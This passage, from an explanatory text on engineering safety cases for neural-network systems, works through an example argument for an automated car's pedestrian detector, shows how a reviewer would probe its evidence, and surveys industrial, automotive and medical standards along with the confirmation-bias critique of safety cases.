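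A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as a limit on the failure probability. Evidence is a record of something people did or observed, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim and what else has to be true. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, breaking the top claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) presents such a tree for a deep network. Dong and colleagues start with the whole vehicle and work down to its classifier.

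Carmakers could justify simpler driver-assistance systems by collecting the documents that standards require. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that this is not enough for automated driving and recommends developing the safety argument alongside the vehicle. Each document can be correct even if two of them describe different versions of the network.

### One branch for the pedestrian detector

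Along with the failure limit derived earlier, the claim has to name the software version and the operational design domain. For example, the claim could be that version 4.2 of the detector fails in at most 1 conflict in 1,000 within its domain, which excludes fast roads, unlit roads at night and heavy rain.

Tests of the network on simulated conflicts leave out late outputs, dirty lenses and hardware faults. The table therefore divides an allowance of 100 failures per 100,000 conflicts among four causes. All the figures are invented.

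| Cause of failure | Allowance | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses the pedestrian | 80 | 3,744 conflicts without a failure, simulated or staged on a track | The conflicts are realistic, independent and in the same mix as in use |
| The output reaches the brakes too late | 10 | 30,000 timed runs on the car's own computer, none of them late | The runs load the computer as heavily as busy traffic does |
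| Dirt blocks the camera unnoticed | 9 | Records of dirty lenses and tests of the camera's self-check | The test dirt resembles road dirt |
| A hardware fault corrupts the network | 1 | Fault injection and beam tests | The car reloads the weights at every start |

The hardware allowance is generous. At the 32 FIT calculated earlier for flipped weights, a car that reloads its weights before every one-hour drive would have a dangerously corrupted weight in fewer than 1 in 10 million conflicts.

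If each of the four limits holds with 95% confidence, the total may hold with only 80% confidence, because the four 5% chances of error can add up. To be 95% confident in the total, the maker could demonstrate each limit with 98.75% confidence. That raises the number of conflicts in the top row from 3,744 to 5,476.

Other methods support the assumptions. Running the same scenarios in the simulator and on the track helps show that the simulated conflicts are realistic. Searches with altered images and generated scenarios can reveal kinds of clothing or weather missing from the test mix. A formal proof can establish a narrow property, for instance that the detector's distance estimate stays within a stated range for a stated set of inputs. After release, field monitoring checks the top claim itself.

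Evidence from development can reduce the number of tests if it justifies some confidence beforehand. To connect the two, Zhao and colleagues split the network's failure probability $G$ into three parts:

$$G = (G - G_{\text{design}}) + (G_{\text{design}} - G_{\text{best}}) + G_{\text{best}}$$

Here $G_{\text{design}}$ is the lowest failure probability that any network of the same design could reach, and $G_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest that any classifier could reach. If the three values were 8, 5 and 2 in 10,000, better training could remove 3 failures in 10,000 and a better design another 3. The last 2 would remain, because some images are so unclear that people label them differently. Zhao and colleagues argue that good development work aims to reduce the first two parts to zero. Evidence of that work gives the evaluator some initial confidence. The evaluator then uses conservative Bayesian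 inference to raise that confidence as the system operates without failure.

Nobody can observe $G_{\text{design}}$ or $G_{\text{best}}$ for a real detector, so the initial confidence is still a judgement about how well the developers did their work.

### How a reviewer attacks the branch

A reviewer can start by checking the version number on each test log. If the maker ran 2,744 of the 3,744 conflicts on version 4.1 and then retrained the network, only the other 1,000 count directly for version 4.2, and they support a limit of about 1 in 330. The maker can rerun the simulated conflicts on the new version, but has to stage the track tests again.

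The mix of conditions in the tests may also differ from real use. Suppose the maker tested in summer, and only 187 of the 3,744 conflicts (5%) were after dark. A detector that failed on 1.6% of conflicts after dark and on none by day would still have about a 5% chance of passing. In a northern winter, with 40% of conflicts after dark, it would fail on 6.4 of every 1,000 conflicts. The reviewer should ask for the number of tests in each important condition as well as the total.

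It is harder to notice when a maker has used the same data twice. In the earlier Bayesian example, an evaluator with 90% prior confidence needed 830 failure-free conflicts to reach 95%. Suppose the 90% was based on those same 830 conflicts, and the evaluator would otherwise have been 50% confident. Counting the conflicts only once then gives a final confidence of 68%. The overlap can be indirect, for instance when a maker builds its simulator from the recordings it uses to test the detector. A register that lists every use of every recording makes such overlaps easier to find.

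The reviewer should also question the statistical assumptions that the network is frozen, the operational profile does not change and demands are independent. Zhao and colleagues consider the effect of dependence negligible when failures are rare, but say that this needs more study. Later results from Salako and Muhammad, described above, give reason for more caution.

When the evidence is insufficient, Zhao and colleagues suggest operating the system under restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. This works only if the restricted operation produces the missing evidence. A fleet that drives only by day can accumulate millions of miles without showing how well its detector works at night.

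Some cars use a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. With no separate detector to assess, their makers have to base more of the safety case on tests of the whole vehicle. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model of this kind that also accepts instructions in words. These instructions add hazards, such as a passenger telling the car to turn when the road is not clear.

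### Numbers, methods and arguments

Regulators and standards bodies differ in how much they leave for the maker to argue. Standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (industry) | In use | Numerical limits and prescribed methods |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (industry) | Published January 2024 | Nothing binding; it gives guidance |
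| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment, and outside assessment of some learned safety components |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | In use | A numerical limit for random hardware faults, prescribed methods and a safety case |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | Published 2022 | A justified argument, with targets set by the maker |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published 2024 | A justified argument and a development process for AI |
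| UL 4600 (cars) | First published 2020 | A safety case |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Adopted 2022 | A justified argument, with an indicative number |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (cars) | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 | A safety case |
| GB 44721-2026 (cars in China) | In force from 1 July 2027 | A safety case and confirmatory tests |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance | Final on planned changes (December 2024); wider draft from January 2025 | Recommended evidence, with no general pass mark |
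| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Clinical evidence, in an amount the maker has to justify |

#### Industrial control

IEC 61508 sets a failure limit for each safety integrity level (SIL), but engineers calculate compliance mainly from random hardware failures. For software, the standard recommends development and testing techniques that become stricter at higher levels. A network with fixed weights that misreads an input will normally misread it every time, as a faulty program would, so the hardware calculation does not include the error. An evaluator who wants a failure rate for the network has to estimate it by statistical testing.

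*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. A reactor with a verified backup controller fits the second case. Its engineers can make the SIL claim for only the backup, its switch and its sensors, leaving out the network. The rate calculated earlier for such a reactor, one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

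TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's page for Part 1, the requirements cover the same three uses, and engineers should apply them together with existing safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

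The EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers a network that developers freeze before installation. The regulation applies to machines in a chemical plant, such as a powered mixer, while other rules cover most hazards of the chemical reaction.

#### Cars

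ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. The 10 FIT hardware limit mentioned earlier comes from its strictest level. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a detector that misses a person in a dark coat. It requires the maker to set and justify its own acceptance criterion. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) adds requirements for AI in road vehicles and explains how to apply ISO 26262 to that AI. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for road performance.

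The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. The regulation's suggested limit is one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a maker may justify a different measure. A maker that relied only on driving data would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that its system meets this limit.

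In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving that share technical requirements. Countries that apply the first, UN Regulation No. 185, will recognise each other's approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that countries including the United States and China can turn into national law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the United Nations' treaty notice of 30 July (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will not take effect if more than a fifth of them do.

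Both texts require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the texts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single performance threshold.

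The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, as in British law. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have makers explain how they apply this benchmark. They could compare the car with a model of a good driver or define the behaviour expected of a good driver. Two makers could therefore meet the same legal standard with different limits for their pedestrian detectors.

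The United States does not have to copy the template. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country must start its national process but may give written notice that it cannot adopt the rules. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 covers cars, buses and goods vehicles that drive themselves under some or most conditions. It excludes automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Its benchmark is a competent, attentive driver. Compliance involves a review of the company, an audit of its safety case, and third-party tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* by SESEC, a European project that follows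 Chinese standards. The third-party tests are valuable because they don't depend on the maker's choice of evidence, though no short test could establish a limit of 1 in 1,000.

China may later adopt more prescriptive rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that a draft traffic law would require automated cars to pass a test of whether they follow road rules. Regulators are also consulting until 10 December 2026 on guidance for testing cars driven by end-to-end networks.

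#### Medical devices

The FDA judges each device on the evidence in its application. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software recommends describing the training and test data, reporting performance for relevant groups of patients and planning how to monitor the device after release. The FDA sets no general minimum sensitivity, and the 85% target in the 2018 eye-screening trial applied only to the device tested.

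FDA guidance on planned changes addresses the problem that evidence from an older version may not apply to a new one. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the retinal network, a plan might allow retraining for one new camera, provided that the new version passes a test on patients whose photographs the developers have never used. Adding a different eye disease would fall outside that plan.

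The EU Medical Device Regulation requires makers to justify how much clinical evidence their device needs and to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classed AI devices that need such a review as high-risk. It required them to have suitable accuracy and human oversight but did not set an error rate.

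### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe may look harder for evidence that it is than for evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in 2011 in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She recommended that analysts try to show the system is unsafe, and noted that little research had tested whether safety cases work.

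The best-known example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A carmaker whose cars have driven millions of miles without incident could easily make the same assumption.

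Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases". Other defenders reply that every approval depends on an argument, even if nobody writes it down, and that a reviewer can challenge a written one. This is a good reply only if the reviewer has the time, skill and data to challenge the argument.

Another response is to build the case by eliminative argumentation, a method developed by John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. The team building the case lists reasons why each claim might be false, and confidence grows only as the team rules them out. For the detector, the list would include the retrained version, the summer test mix and the reused recordings. UL 4600 similarly gives the maker long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider. These lists make it harder to ignore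 a known problem, but a team will not list a hazard it has never thought of.

The maker can also state in advance which results would overturn the claim. If the detector's true failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 conflicts, the chance of four or more failures in the first 1,000 recorded conflicts is at most about 2%. Before anyone has a reason to explain such failures away, the maker could commit in the safety case to restricting the cars and reopening the argument if that many occur.
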